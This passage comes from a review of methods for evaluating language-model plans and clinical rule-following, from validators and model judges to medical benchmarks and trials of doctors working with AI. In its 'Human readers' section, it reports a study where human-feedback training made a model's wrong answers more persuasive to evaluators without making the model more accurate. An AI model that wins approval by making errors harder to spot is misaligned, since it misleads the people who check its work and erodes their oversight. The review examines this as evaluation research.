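| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.47 | 3.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6.15 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.53 | 6.76 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.54 | 7.10 |

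Self-review clearly helped two of the six models, but 65% of GPT-5.4's revised plans and 56% of Claude's still contained a failure. The checklist may also explain much of the gain, because it listed the hazards to look for. GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.70 failures without any review when the prompt included examples of latent failures.

People can also use a model judge to pick the best of several attempts, but extra attempts help little if the judge can't identify the good one. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which ten leading agents could not reliably tell which of their own attempts had succeeded.

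A judge that works out every state itself should do better than one that only checks whether a plan sounds plausible. The strongest models of late 2026 can write more than a hundred legal moves in a row, so they can probably check them too. Their skill at sliding puzzles is weaker evidence that they would notice an error such as raw bacon next to the bread.

### Human readers

People can also become worse at spotting errors as models become more persuasive. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. The researchers compared answers from before and after training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions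 and 18 on the programming problems.

The readers in that experiment were short of time and were not judging plans. But the same cause could affect plans, because a reward based on human approval also rewards errors that people miss. A reward based on a validator's result avoids this problem for the rules the validator checks.

Specialists with training and enough time can do better. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) asked seven cancer doctors to mark errors in texts that a model had written for patients. Two doctors read each text, and their agreement on which paragraphs had critical errors, those that could harm a patient, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Despite this agreement, both doctors could have missed the same error. Doctors in a busy clinic may also check less carefully because of automation bias, the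 tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

### Scores that rise while the errors get worse

The same study shows how far automatic scores can diverge from expert judgment. A tumour board is a meeting of specialists who recommend cancer treatment. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the boards' technical reports in plain German, once with instructions alone and once with an added example by an expert. Pakull and colleagues calculated the similarity scores by comparing the results with texts that an oncologist had written for 47 cases. The doctors looked for errors in both versions for 25 of those cases:

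| Measure | Instructions alone | With an expert's example |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the oncologist's text (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Similarity in meaning, as scored by a program (up to 1) | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Texts with at least one critical error | 5 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

The example probably caused both changes. The model copied the oncologist's style from it, which raised the similarity scores, but also copied medical content. In some texts, the model recommended the drug from the example to a patient for whom it was unsuitable.

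The increase in critical errors was not statistically significant, and doctors examined only one model, which was explaining treatment decisions rather than planning. The result is still a good reason not to use similarity as a measure of safety, because changing one drug name can make a text dangerous while leaving almost every word the same.

Each way of checking a plan has its own blind spots and costs:

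| Method | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference text | A single wrong step in familiar wording | Writing the reference texts |
| Rubric, with points for each quality | A fatal error in a plan that scores well overall | Writing the criteria and scoring each plan |
| Model judge | Errors that show up only when someone works out the state | Testing the judge against experts |
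| Expert reading | Errors in fluent text, especially under time pressure | Skilled people's time |
| Replay by a validator | Rules that nobody wrote down, and errors in the starting state | Writing the rules in a formal language |

A rubric can be made stricter by disqualifying any text with a critical error, however good the rest is, as Pakull and colleagues did. A model judge costs little to run, but in their earlier study of four tumour-board reports it could not distinguish a safe simplification from a factual error. Expert reading required 100 assessments for 50 texts.

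Of these methods, only replay computes every state exactly, and the validator VAL also identifies the first forbidden action, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains. Where the rules are already in a formal language, it makes sense to run the validator first and then have experts look for what it can't detect, such as a missing rule, an out-of-date record or a plan that is legal but unwise.

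## Tests of whether models carry out clinical rules

Some medical decisions follow rules almost as explicit as those of a block puzzle. Scoring tables assign points to each finding, and many treatment guidelines are decision trees. Researchers can use these rules to work out the right answer for any patient they invent, then compare it with a model's answer.

Most of these tests end in one decision, such as a risk category or a treatment. They measure whether a model applies a rule correctly, but not whether it can put a series of actions in a valid order. Their results also depend on how researchers decided the right answers, some of which clinicians would dispute.

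### A score that the model knew exactly

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors can use the revised Geneva score to estimate how likely a patient is to have one:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age over 65 | 1 |
| Earlier clot in a deep vein or the lungs | 3 |
| Surgery or a leg fracture in the past month | 2 |
| Active cancer | 2 |
| Pain in one leg | 3 |
| Coughing up blood | 2 |
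| Heart rate of 75 to 94 | 3 |
| Heart rate of 95 or more | 5 |
| Pain on pressing a deep leg vein, with swelling of one leg | 4 |

A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 10 intermediate risk, and 11 or more high risk. A patient aged 72 (1 point) with a heart rate of 104 (5), active cancer (2) and pain in one leg (3) scores 11, which is high risk. Someone who forgot the point for age would get 10 and put the patient in the intermediate group.

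In *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, Heston and Hwang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on this rule between June and August 2026. They first listed the findings without naming the score and asked how many points each should get. The model gave the exact published points in all ten repetitions, and did so ten more times when the researchers put the findings in everyday language and changed their order.

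They then described a patient for each of the 2⁷ × 3 = 384 possible combinations of seven yes-or-no findings and three heart-rate bands. For each patient, they asked the model for one word: low, intermediate or high. They never named the score or told the model to use it.

They used two wordings. For the patient above, the longer one mentions the cancer and the leg pain and states that the other four findings are absent. The shorter one mentions only the cancer and the leg pain, and adds that anything unlisted is absent. Both give the age and heart rate, so they contain the same information. The model classified all 384 patients twice with each wording:

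| Result for Claude Opus 4.8 | Longer wording | Shorter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Category agrees with the score | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-risk patients classified as low risk | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Same category on both runs | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| Correct total, among answers that named a Geneva score and gave a total | 104 of 197 | 89 of 97 |

The score puts 217 of the 384 patients in the high-risk group, so answering "high" every time would have agreed with it in 56.5% of cases. With the longer wording, the model agreed with the score less often than that. When its categories differed from the score's, they were almost always too low.

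### Was it a failure to apply the rule?

Since nobody told the model to use the Geneva score, a different category is not necessarily a mistake. But the model named a Geneva score in 91% of the answers that showed any working, and many of its totals were wrong. The wording barely affected how often it chose the score, but greatly affected how often it added up the points correctly.

Another check is that, under any scoring rule in which findings only add risk, a patient who has all of another patient's findings and at least one more should never get a lower category. Heston and Hwang compared 12,738 such pairs, and the patient with more findings got a lower category in 2.3% to 3.3% of them, depending on the run. No rule of this kind could produce those answers, but they are too rare to account for most of the disagreement.

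Asking for a one-word answer may have made the model less accurate. About three-quarters of its answers showed no working. With the shorter wording, 92% of the totals it wrote out were right, but only 63% of all its categories matched the score, which suggests that it did worse when it answered directly. This comparison is uneven because the model showed its working for only some patients. Sinha and colleagues also found that models had trouble keeping a running total when they answered without written reasoning. With the longer wording, nearly half the totals were wrong even when the model showed its working.

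Heston and Hwang think listing the absent findings was probably the main cause of the difference between the wordings. They have not isolated that cause, since the longer prompt also contains more text, and they wrote the shorter one only after seeing the first results.

The model may also have partly counted a patient's findings instead of adding up their points. The researchers compared patients with equal scores but different numbers of findings. For instance, a patient with an earlier clot and a painful, swollen leg scores 7, and so does one who is over 65, has cancer, had recent surgery and is coughing up blood. In such pairs, the model put the patient with fewer findings in the lower category more often than in the higher one. This happened with the shorter wording too, so listing the absent findings can't be the whole explanation.

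The published points and cutoffs determine the reference answer, so no clinician would dispute the totals, though some might dispute the category as a judgement about a patient. The widely used Wells rule, for example, also takes into account whether the doctor thinks another diagnosis is more likely. The patients were invented and had no outcomes, so the study can't show whose categories were medically better. It covers only one model and one score, but it is good evidence that a model can know a rule perfectly and apply it unreliably. It doesn't test planning, because the points can be added in any order.

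### Guidelines as decision trees

A treatment guideline involves more steps than a score, because each answer determines the next question. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, May 2025) is a test built from 55 decision trees published by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American group of cancer centres. Language models wrote a patient description for each path through a tree. The model being tested must choose what to do next from all the tree's end points, and the correct answer is the end point of the path used to write the description.

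GPT-4.1 did best of the 25 models. The models mostly answered from memory, so a wrong answer could mean that a model had never learned the guideline. Most models improved when Li and colleagues put the relevant tree in the prompt. The medical model Meditron-70B's score rose from 23.0% to 46.2% on a measure that gives more weight to questions with more options.

Cancer doctors would probably accept the trees but dispute some of the questions. Six medical experts rated 500 of the 16,000 original questions, and a model trained on their ratings scored the clinical quality of the rest. The final set has 7,747 questions. In one sample question, the plan for a man with leukaemia is to start six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy. The model must choose the next step in consolidation therapy, and the correct option is "arsenic trioxide consolidation", so it could copy the answer from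 the question. Another option is a clinical trial, which a doctor might also defend.

In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can follow a guideline that they always supply. To build the test, MEGA-CDP, they had GPT-5.2 turn 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into decision trees and write a case for each path. The model being tested must list its decision steps as well as its final decision.

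GPT-5.4 Mini, acting as judge, scores how well each of the model's steps matches each step of the reference path, from 0 to 1. An alignment program then pairs the steps in order. With *K* pairs, the *pathway consistency cost* is

PCC = (1/*K*) × Σ (1 − match score of each pair).

Suppose the reference path has three steps, and a model gives the first and last perfectly but omits the middle one. The program has to pair the middle step with one of the two steps the model gave. If the middle step matches neither, the penalty is (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or 33%.

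In one version of the test, the model reads the whole case at once. In the other, it has to ask a simulated patient for one piece of information at a time, and its questions count as its path:

| Model | Correct decision, whole case | Path cost, whole case | Correct decision, asking questions | Path cost, asking questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 32.4% | 45.4% | 55.9% |
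| Qwen3-235B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 26.6% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 44.6% | 28.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 28.4% | 23.7% | 67.4% |

GPT-5.4 followed the reference path most closely when it had the whole case, yet it got the final decision wrong more often than the other three models did. Qwen3-235B made the most correct decisions but had a much higher path cost. A correct decision is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the guideline's steps, and a model that follows most of them can still reach the wrong decision.

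All four models did far worse when they had to ask for the facts. GPT-5.4 failed to complete about a quarter of those conversations, but its score would have been at most 49% even if all the unfinished ones were counted as correct.

The path scores are easier to dispute than the decision scores. If a treatment requires two conditions, a doctor can usually check either one first, but the alignment counts any order that differs from the reference path as a deviation. This matters most in the conversations, where doctors vary the order of their questions for good reasons. Two people who compared pairs of paths agreed with the score's ranking 90% of the time, but they were judging closeness to the reference, so their agreement doesn't show that higher-scoring paths are better medicine.

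Reviewers, including both language models and people, found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths and 1% of the cases they checked. This suggests the cases fit the trees. A doctor could still object that a tree leaves out some of the judgement a written guideline allows.

### The same guideline, applied by a model and by a program

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested MedDEx, a system in which a program, rather than the language model, applies the guideline. The model reads the case and fills in a list of facts, such as whether the cancer has spread. The program uses those facts to follow the decision tree. The model then writes an answer using only the options the program has left open.

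For comparison, they had the same model do everything in a single call, with the same guideline. They used two small open models:

| Score out of 100 | Model alone | Model with rule program |
|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP conclusions, Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 96.3 |
| MEGA-CDP conclusions, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3 | 92.2 |
| MedGUIDE answers, Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| MedGUIDE answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7 | 69.3 |

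The program helped on MEGA-CDP because each path leads to one conclusion and the case contains every fact needed to reach it, so the program can determine the answer once the model has read the facts correctly. On MedGUIDE, several options may remain after the program has applied the rules, and the small model still has to choose between them. Even with the program, about 30% of the MedGUIDE answers were wrong. But a 70% score doesn't show that a model broke the guideline in 30% of cases, because some questions may not have enough information to single out one answer.

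The MEGA-CDP figures are average scores from a judge model, not percentages of cases. By Chen and colleagues' measure, Qwen3-8B made the correct decision in only 60.9% of the same cases. Lu and colleagues compiled the program's rules from the benchmark's own trees, so the gain from the program is also a gain in agreement with those trees. If GPT-5.2 misread a guideline when it built a tree, the program would repeat the mistake and still receive a full score.

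Using more model calls instead of the program did not raise the score. MedAgents, a system in which several copies of a model discuss a case as specialists, made about 20 calls per case with Qwen3-8B and scored 77.2 on MEGA-CDP, lower than the single call. These results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the gap could be much smaller for the leading models of late 2026.

### Lung cancer cases with the facts held fixed

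MedDEx's advantage could come partly from its list of facts, not only from its rule program. A more direct comparison uses LungCURE, a set of 1,000 lung cancer records that Fangyu Hao and colleagues published in 2026. Lu and colleagues sorted the treatment decisions into nine scenarios, whose entry rules apply in a fixed order. For instance, if the cancer has spread, the scenario depends first on whether the cancer has a mutation that a drug can target, then on whether it has progressed despite earlier treatment.

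They gave a small model and the program identical patient facts and the correct cancer stage. Each had to choose the scenario:

| Who chose, and with what help | Exact scenario | Right broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| Model, with the entry rules as well | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| Model, with the rules and written reasoning | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| Program | 79.9% | 94.2% |

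The facts were the same, so misreading the record can't explain the gap of about 20 points. With written reasoning, the model chose the right broad group as often as the program did, but the reasoning didn't help it pick the exact scenario. Adding nine worked examples lowered its score for picking the exact scenario to 35.4%.

The program depends just as much on correct facts. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, the program chose the clinician's scenario in 67.0% of cases when given structured facts, but in 24.7% when given a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the cancer stage. In one case, a patient had a small tumour removed and one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer. Another system recorded the nodes as clear, so it assigned the wrong stage, although it named the right drug.

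The reference answers in LungCURE come from the treating clinicians' plans, which a keyword program sorted into the nine scenarios. No independent panel reviewed the answers. A doctor may depart from a guideline for a good reason, and the keyword program may misclassify a plan, so the rule program's disagreements with the reference answers (20%) aren't necessarily errors.

### Deciding when to refer a patient

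General practitioners have to decide which patients they can treat and which need a specialist or a hospital. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision with 2,428 cases built from records of real visits. The model being tested has ten turns, in which it can ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer. GPT-4o-mini plays the patient.

The software allows only legal actions at each stage, so a model can't prescribe treatment before making a diagnosis. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure whether models would follow the right order unprompted. The safety constraint is about the final choice, and a model violates it by treating a patient who needs a referral or by referring one who doesn't. The test set has 201 patients who need a referral, whom the researchers call high-risk, and 284 who don't:

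| Model | Correct diagnosis | Missed referrals | Unneeded referrals | Correct final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0% | 67.2% | 27.8% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 47.8% | 41.5% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1% | 51.2% | 38.4% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 77.1% | 13.4% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7% | 40.3% | 71.8% | 41.2% |

The researchers conclude that even the models that diagnose best violate safety constraints in over half of the high-risk cases. That is true of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked second in diagnosis, missed slightly less than half of the referrals.

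Treating every patient locally would be correct in 58.6% of the cases, which is better than every model in the table except Claude Sonnet 4.6. If patients were referred at random, the rates of missed and unnecessary referrals would add up to about 100%, whatever the share of patients referred. They add up to 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and to about 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so these models hardly distinguished the patients who needed a referral from those who didn't, at least by the benchmark's labels.

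Some errors are dangerous. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B found a rectal mass in a patient with bloody stools, diagnosed cancer and tried to treat it in general practice instead of referring the patient. The prompt required referral when local care was "unsafe or insufficient", but did not list the conditions that qualify. The test therefore measures clinical judgement more than obedience to an explicit rule.

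Two senior physicians, with 35 and 41 years of experience, reviewed the recorded decision in each case. The benchmark keeps only cases that both accepted on every point, which makes obvious labelling errors unlikely but also removes the borderline cases, which may be the hardest in practice. The researchers acknowledge that referral customs differ between institutions, so other doctors could still disagree about some of the remaining cases. A model that has never seen the local customs can't be expected to match all of them.

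In the same study, the researchers first limited models to two actions, diagnosing and treating, and supplied the information that the other four actions would have revealed. As they added those four actions, the share of correct diagnoses fell for every model they compared, by up to 21 percentage points. The largest average drop, 7 points, came when models had to choose which tests to order.

### Recommendations in conversation

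*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined many more guidelines in less depth. Its benchmark, CPGBench, has 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. One is that people who are pregnant after weight-loss surgery should ask their surgical unit for advice about folic acid and other nutrients. GPT-4o extracted the recommendations, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation for each one in which a clinician applies it to a patient.

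In the detection task, a model reads the whole conversation and has to identify any recommendations in it. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply. GPT-4o then judges whether the reply contains the recommendation. The eight models, all released by August 2025, received no tools or guideline text:

| Model | Detection | Adherence | Adherence, safety-critical recommendations |
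|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

Tan and colleagues describe the difference as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. But a model can pass the detection task by finding a recommendation in the text, even one it didn't already know, so some failures in the adherence task may come from missing knowledge. The guidelines come from nine countries and regions with different health systems, which adds to this problem.

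Clinicians would probably accept most of the recommendations but dispute some of the scoring. When clinicians reviewed 1,500 of the conversations, they gave full marks to more than 92% of them as a suitable lead-in to the recommendation. But a careful doctor might reasonably ask another question first, and the benchmark would count that reply as a failure.

GPT-4o can also score adherence only as "yes" or "no". Human reviewers checked a sample of these scores and judged about 44% of the replies to be partly correct. GPT-4o had given full credit to fewer than half of those. In one reply it accepted, the model mentioned immunotherapy in general, while the guideline recommended a specific drug, tebentafusp, for a rare eye cancer.

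## Studies with patient cases and clinicians

Real patients often have several reasonable treatment plans, whereas a scoring table gives one right answer for each patient. The medical record seldom shows which plan would have worked best, so researchers who test models on real cases have to choose what to compare the model's plan with. They may use the treatment the patient received, the opinion of an expert panel, or the findings of another doctor who examined the same patient. Studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons.

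### Hospital cases from 2024

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, ran an early large test using the records of 2,400 emergency department patients. All had abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis or an inflamed gallbladder, pancreas or colon. Each model began with only the patient's account of the illness. It had to request an examination, laboratory tests and scans, then name a diagnosis and a treatment. The test covered only Llama 2 and models derived from it, all from 2023, because data-use rules excluded GPT-4.

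On 80 of the cases, with all the facts supplied, the models were right 16 to 25 percentage points less often than four hospital doctors. Across all the cases, having to ask for the facts lowered the models' accuracy by 11 to 13 points. Their treatment plans covered common steps, such as removing an inflamed appendix, but rarely included surgery for a perforated colon. The models also failed at a task with an explicit rule. When Llama 2 Chat received test results along with the normal range, it recognised only 26.5% of the low results as low.

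The models are obsolete, but the design is still more demanding than in many newer studies, which supply all the facts at the start.

### Knowing facts and judging cases

Llama 2 and its relatives had done well on medical exams, so these results suggested a gap between knowing medicine and handling a patient. The evidence for such a gap in newer models is mixed. Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, gave 125 questions from China's qualifying exam for prenatal ultrasound to two doctors and three models (ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4) in March and April 2026. These are the results for three of the five question types:

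| Type of question | The three models | Mid-career doctor | Senior doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact (21 questions) | 90–95% | 90% | 90% |
| Judging a short case (20) | 60–70% | 65% | 95% |
| Linked questions about a developing case (47) | 89–96% | 77% | 94% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models are good at retrieving knowledge but not ready to reason about cases by themselves. The results on the short cases support this conclusion, but those on the linked questions, which also require reasoning about a patient, do not. On the short cases, the senior doctor beat the best model by five questions, and one person can't represent all senior specialists. The exam also tests diagnosis more than treatment.

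Rao, Esmail and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases presented in stages (*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, 2026). The models had to list the possible diagnoses, choose tests, settle on a diagnosis and manage the illness, including its treatment. They did worst at listing the possible diagnoses and best at the final diagnosis, with management in between.

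Many of the models failed on more than 80% of the lists, yet their average accuracy over all questions was between 81% and 90%. A list counts as a failure if it has even one missing or extra item, which is similar to how whole-plan accuracy is scored. The models' average accuracy was only about 8 points lower on the lists than on the choice of tests, so most of the failed lists must have been largely right.

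Rao and colleagues left reasoning settings off wherever they could, so newer models used normally would probably do better. Later questions also come with more information about the patient, so the higher scores for management don't show that a model could manage a patient who hasn't been diagnosed yet.

### From laboratory values to a treatment

Treating liver cancer involves a chain of decisions with fairly explicit rules. Doctors calculate how well the liver works, combine the result with the extent of the tumour and the patient's fitness to find the cancer's stage, and then choose among the treatments recommended for that stage. One common liver score, called MELD, is

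MELD = 10 × (0.957 ln *creatinine* + 0.378 ln *bilirubin* + 1.12 ln *INR* + 0.643).

Creatinine and bilirubin are waste products in the blood, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Another score, Child–Pugh, adds up points for laboratory values and symptoms, much like the Geneva score.

Masthoff, Zipser and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification*, gave OpenAI models the complete reports of 106 patients at a German university hospital. They asked for the scores, the stage and a treatment. Standard calculators supplied the correct scores, and a panel of specialists determined the stage from the same reports. The test of GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned on, took place in April 2026. With a short prompt that left out the formulas, the models did as follows:

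| Step | GPT-4 | o3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child–Pugh score correct | 86.8% | 97.2% | 95.3% |
| MELD score correct | 11.3% | 76.4% | 96.2% |
| Cancer stage correct | 46.2% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Treatment correct or an acceptable alternative | 64.2% | 85.8% | 83.0% |

GPT-4 suggested an acceptable treatment more often than it identified the correct stage, so for at least 18% of the patients, it must have suggested an acceptable treatment after getting the stage wrong.

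GPT-5.4 seldom got the scores wrong, and none of its 14 wrong stages came from a wrong liver score. Nine came from misreading details in the scan reports, such as the number or size of the tumours. A rule program such as MedDEx would have repeated these mistakes.

Spelling out the rules did not help GPT-5.4. With a longer prompt that included the MELD formula and advice on staging, the number of wrong MELD scores rose from 4 to 15 and the number of wrong stages from 14 to 27, though the increase in wrong stages was not statistically significant.

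### Agreement with doctors and correct treatment

The hospital's tumour board had also decided how to treat these 106 patients. In 14 cases, Masthoff and colleagues judged the board's decision wrong and GPT-5.4's suggestion right or acceptable. They think the board had probably overlooked information in the records. A model that agreed with the board every time would therefore have been wrong for at least 13% of the patients, close to GPT-5.4's error rate of 17%.

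A much larger study, *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), measured only how often the models' advice matched the treatment that patients had received. It used the records of 13,614 Korean patients diagnosed between 2008 and 2020. In March 2025, the researchers gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 a table of patient data and the treatment guidelines of the time, and asked for one treatment per patient. Gemini's advice matched most often, in 32.7% of cases, followed by ChatGPT's at 31.1% and Claude's at 26.8%.

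ChatGPT's advice matched the treatment patients had received in 28% of early-stage cases, 39% of intermediate cases and 24% of advanced cases. A mismatch wasn't necessarily bad advice. In 839 of the 2,923 early-stage mismatches, ChatGPT advised surgery where doctors had destroyed the tumour with heat, and both treatments aim at a cure. The registry also lacked details of where the tumour lay, so the models couldn't assess whether surgery was feasible.

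Yang and colleagues then compared survival. In early disease, patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's advice died at a 26% lower rate than the others, after adjustment for other known differences. In advanced disease, they died at a 65% higher rate. These results do not by themselves show that the model gives good advice for early cancer and harmful advice for late cancer.

More likely, the matched and unmatched patients differed to begin with. In early disease, ChatGPT often recommended surgery, while doctors tended to avoid it if the liver was weak, so the unmatched group contained sicker patients. In advanced disease, ChatGPT usually recommended drugs or comfort care, and doctors departed from this mainly for patients in better condition. The cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62.4% of the matched patients but only 23.7% of the unmatched ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the survival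 differences to this selection rather than to the quality of the models' advice. Statistical adjustment can reduce the problem, but it can't account for factors missing from the registry, such as frailty or the patient's wishes.

Agreement also varies widely between studies. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (2026) reports substantial agreement between models and the tumour board at one hospital, though the models differed markedly.

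### Treatments in the wrong order

Cancer treatment often combines surgery, drugs and radiation, and the order matters. Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026), in *When AI joins the table*, gave GPT-4o the referral letters of 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a rare group of cancers, whom a German tumour board had discussed in 2024. Two specialists compared each of the model's plans with the board's:

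| Part of the plan | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Types of treatment | Fully right in 64% of plans, inappropriate in 12% |
| Order and timing | Wrong in 23% |
| Choice of chemotherapy, where relevant | Wrong in 28% |
| Use of the patient's history and other illnesses | Fully right in 86%, ignored in 3% |

A typical ordering error would be operating on a large, aggressive tumour before giving the drugs or radiation that should come first. The specialists accepted any reasonable order, so harmless differences from the board's plan can't explain the 23%.

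In one case, the model wrongly assumed that a patient had already had surgery and recommended postoperative radiation, which is the clinical equivalent of violating a precondition.

The average score was 0.81 out of 1, but only a quarter to a half of the plans earned full marks. GPT-4o is an old model without reasoning training, and the researchers entered all the letters in one long chat, so details of earlier patients could have influenced later answers. The study is therefore better evidence of what such errors look like than of how often current models make them.

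### Harm from what a plan leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures how much harm a plan could do instead of how well it agrees with one doctor. Its 100 cases come from questions that general doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, with details changed to protect the patients. The published results now include tests from 2026.

The researchers used language models to collect possible actions for each case, both good and bad. Three doctors then rated each action from 1 to 9, with higher ratings for actions the plan should include. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. For a simple urinary infection, for example, a plan should include an antibiotic and advice on when to come back, but not opioid painkillers. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors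 rate it as severe.

Among 20 recent or notable models and four medical search tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The search tools, which look up medical literature before answering, had the lowest rates.

A plan that recommended nothing would have had a severe error in 37% of cases. Compared with that, the worst system reduced the number of such cases by only a third, and the best by more than 90%.

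Omissions are hard to notice because every step in an incomplete plan can be sensible. But the scoring may exaggerate their number. The language model that graded the plans often counted an action as missing if it was implied but not stated. Many of the omissions concerned follow-up and advice to the patient, which a doctor might add without prompting. The grading model agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, so any exaggeration comes more from the test's requirements than from careless grading.

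The researchers also wrote ten variants of each case, with changes that specialists had judged irrelevant to the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants, but the search tools declined less than the general models. As in the Geneva score study, a model's advice could depend on details that should not have affected it.

### Doctors with a model's help

Most hospitals would have a doctor review a model's plan, so the quality of the joint decision matters more than the model's own score. Ethan Goh and colleagues tested doctors' decisions with GPT-4 in a randomised trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 doctors worked on five written cases that required decisions about tests and treatment. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual sources.

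Doctors using GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 6.5 percentage points. The doctors using GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. Longer answers tended to earn more points, and adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

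The scoring gave points for good decisions but took none away for bad ones, so a doctor could score higher by listing more options. A separate analysis of harm found no benefit from GPT-4. Graders saw a risk of severe harm in 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it. The trial is good evidence that GPT-4 helped doctors think of more appropriate actions, but not that it made their plans safer.

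A newer trial by Wu and colleagues penalised harmful actions as well as omissions. In it, 101 general doctors each wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Each doctor worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between doctors can't explain the results.

Access to AI again raised the doctors' scores, but they still did worse than the leading models alone. When doctors used GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and they often left out its good suggestions. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than either their own answers or the model's, so they had evidently thought of useful steps that were missing from the model's answers.

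This comparison somewhat favours models because complete written plans score higher, and a doctor may leave out routine follow-up that they would arrange anyway. The same caution applies to a more striking result for Google's medical system AMIE. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated consultations, compared with 37% for primary care doctors. The doctors' low score suggests that the simulation or its scoring differed from ordinary practice. Because the patients were simulated, the study also couldn't test whether the treatments worked.

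### When the advice is wrong

Doctors can safely leave out good suggestions if they also reject bad ones. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors reject bad suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors worked on six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group received correct suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors.

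About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model. Those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI.

Because the researchers assigned the errors at random, the bad advice must have caused the difference. But the trial compares bad advice with good advice, not with no advice, so some of the gap may come from losing the help that correct suggestions gave, even among doctors who rejected the errors. Because the researchers planted the errors, the trial also doesn't show how often a current model would make them. The trial concerned diagnosis, and the effect may differ in size for treatment plans.

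### Advice in two Nigerian clinics

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model's advice about patients who were in the clinic at the time. Between January and May 2025, 21 health workers saw 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. They had three-year diplomas and were not doctors. Each wrote a plan, received the model's comments on it and could then revise it.

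A doctor then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later, the doctor compared the two versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which followed the model's advice. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, and three academic doctors reviewed some of the written notes.

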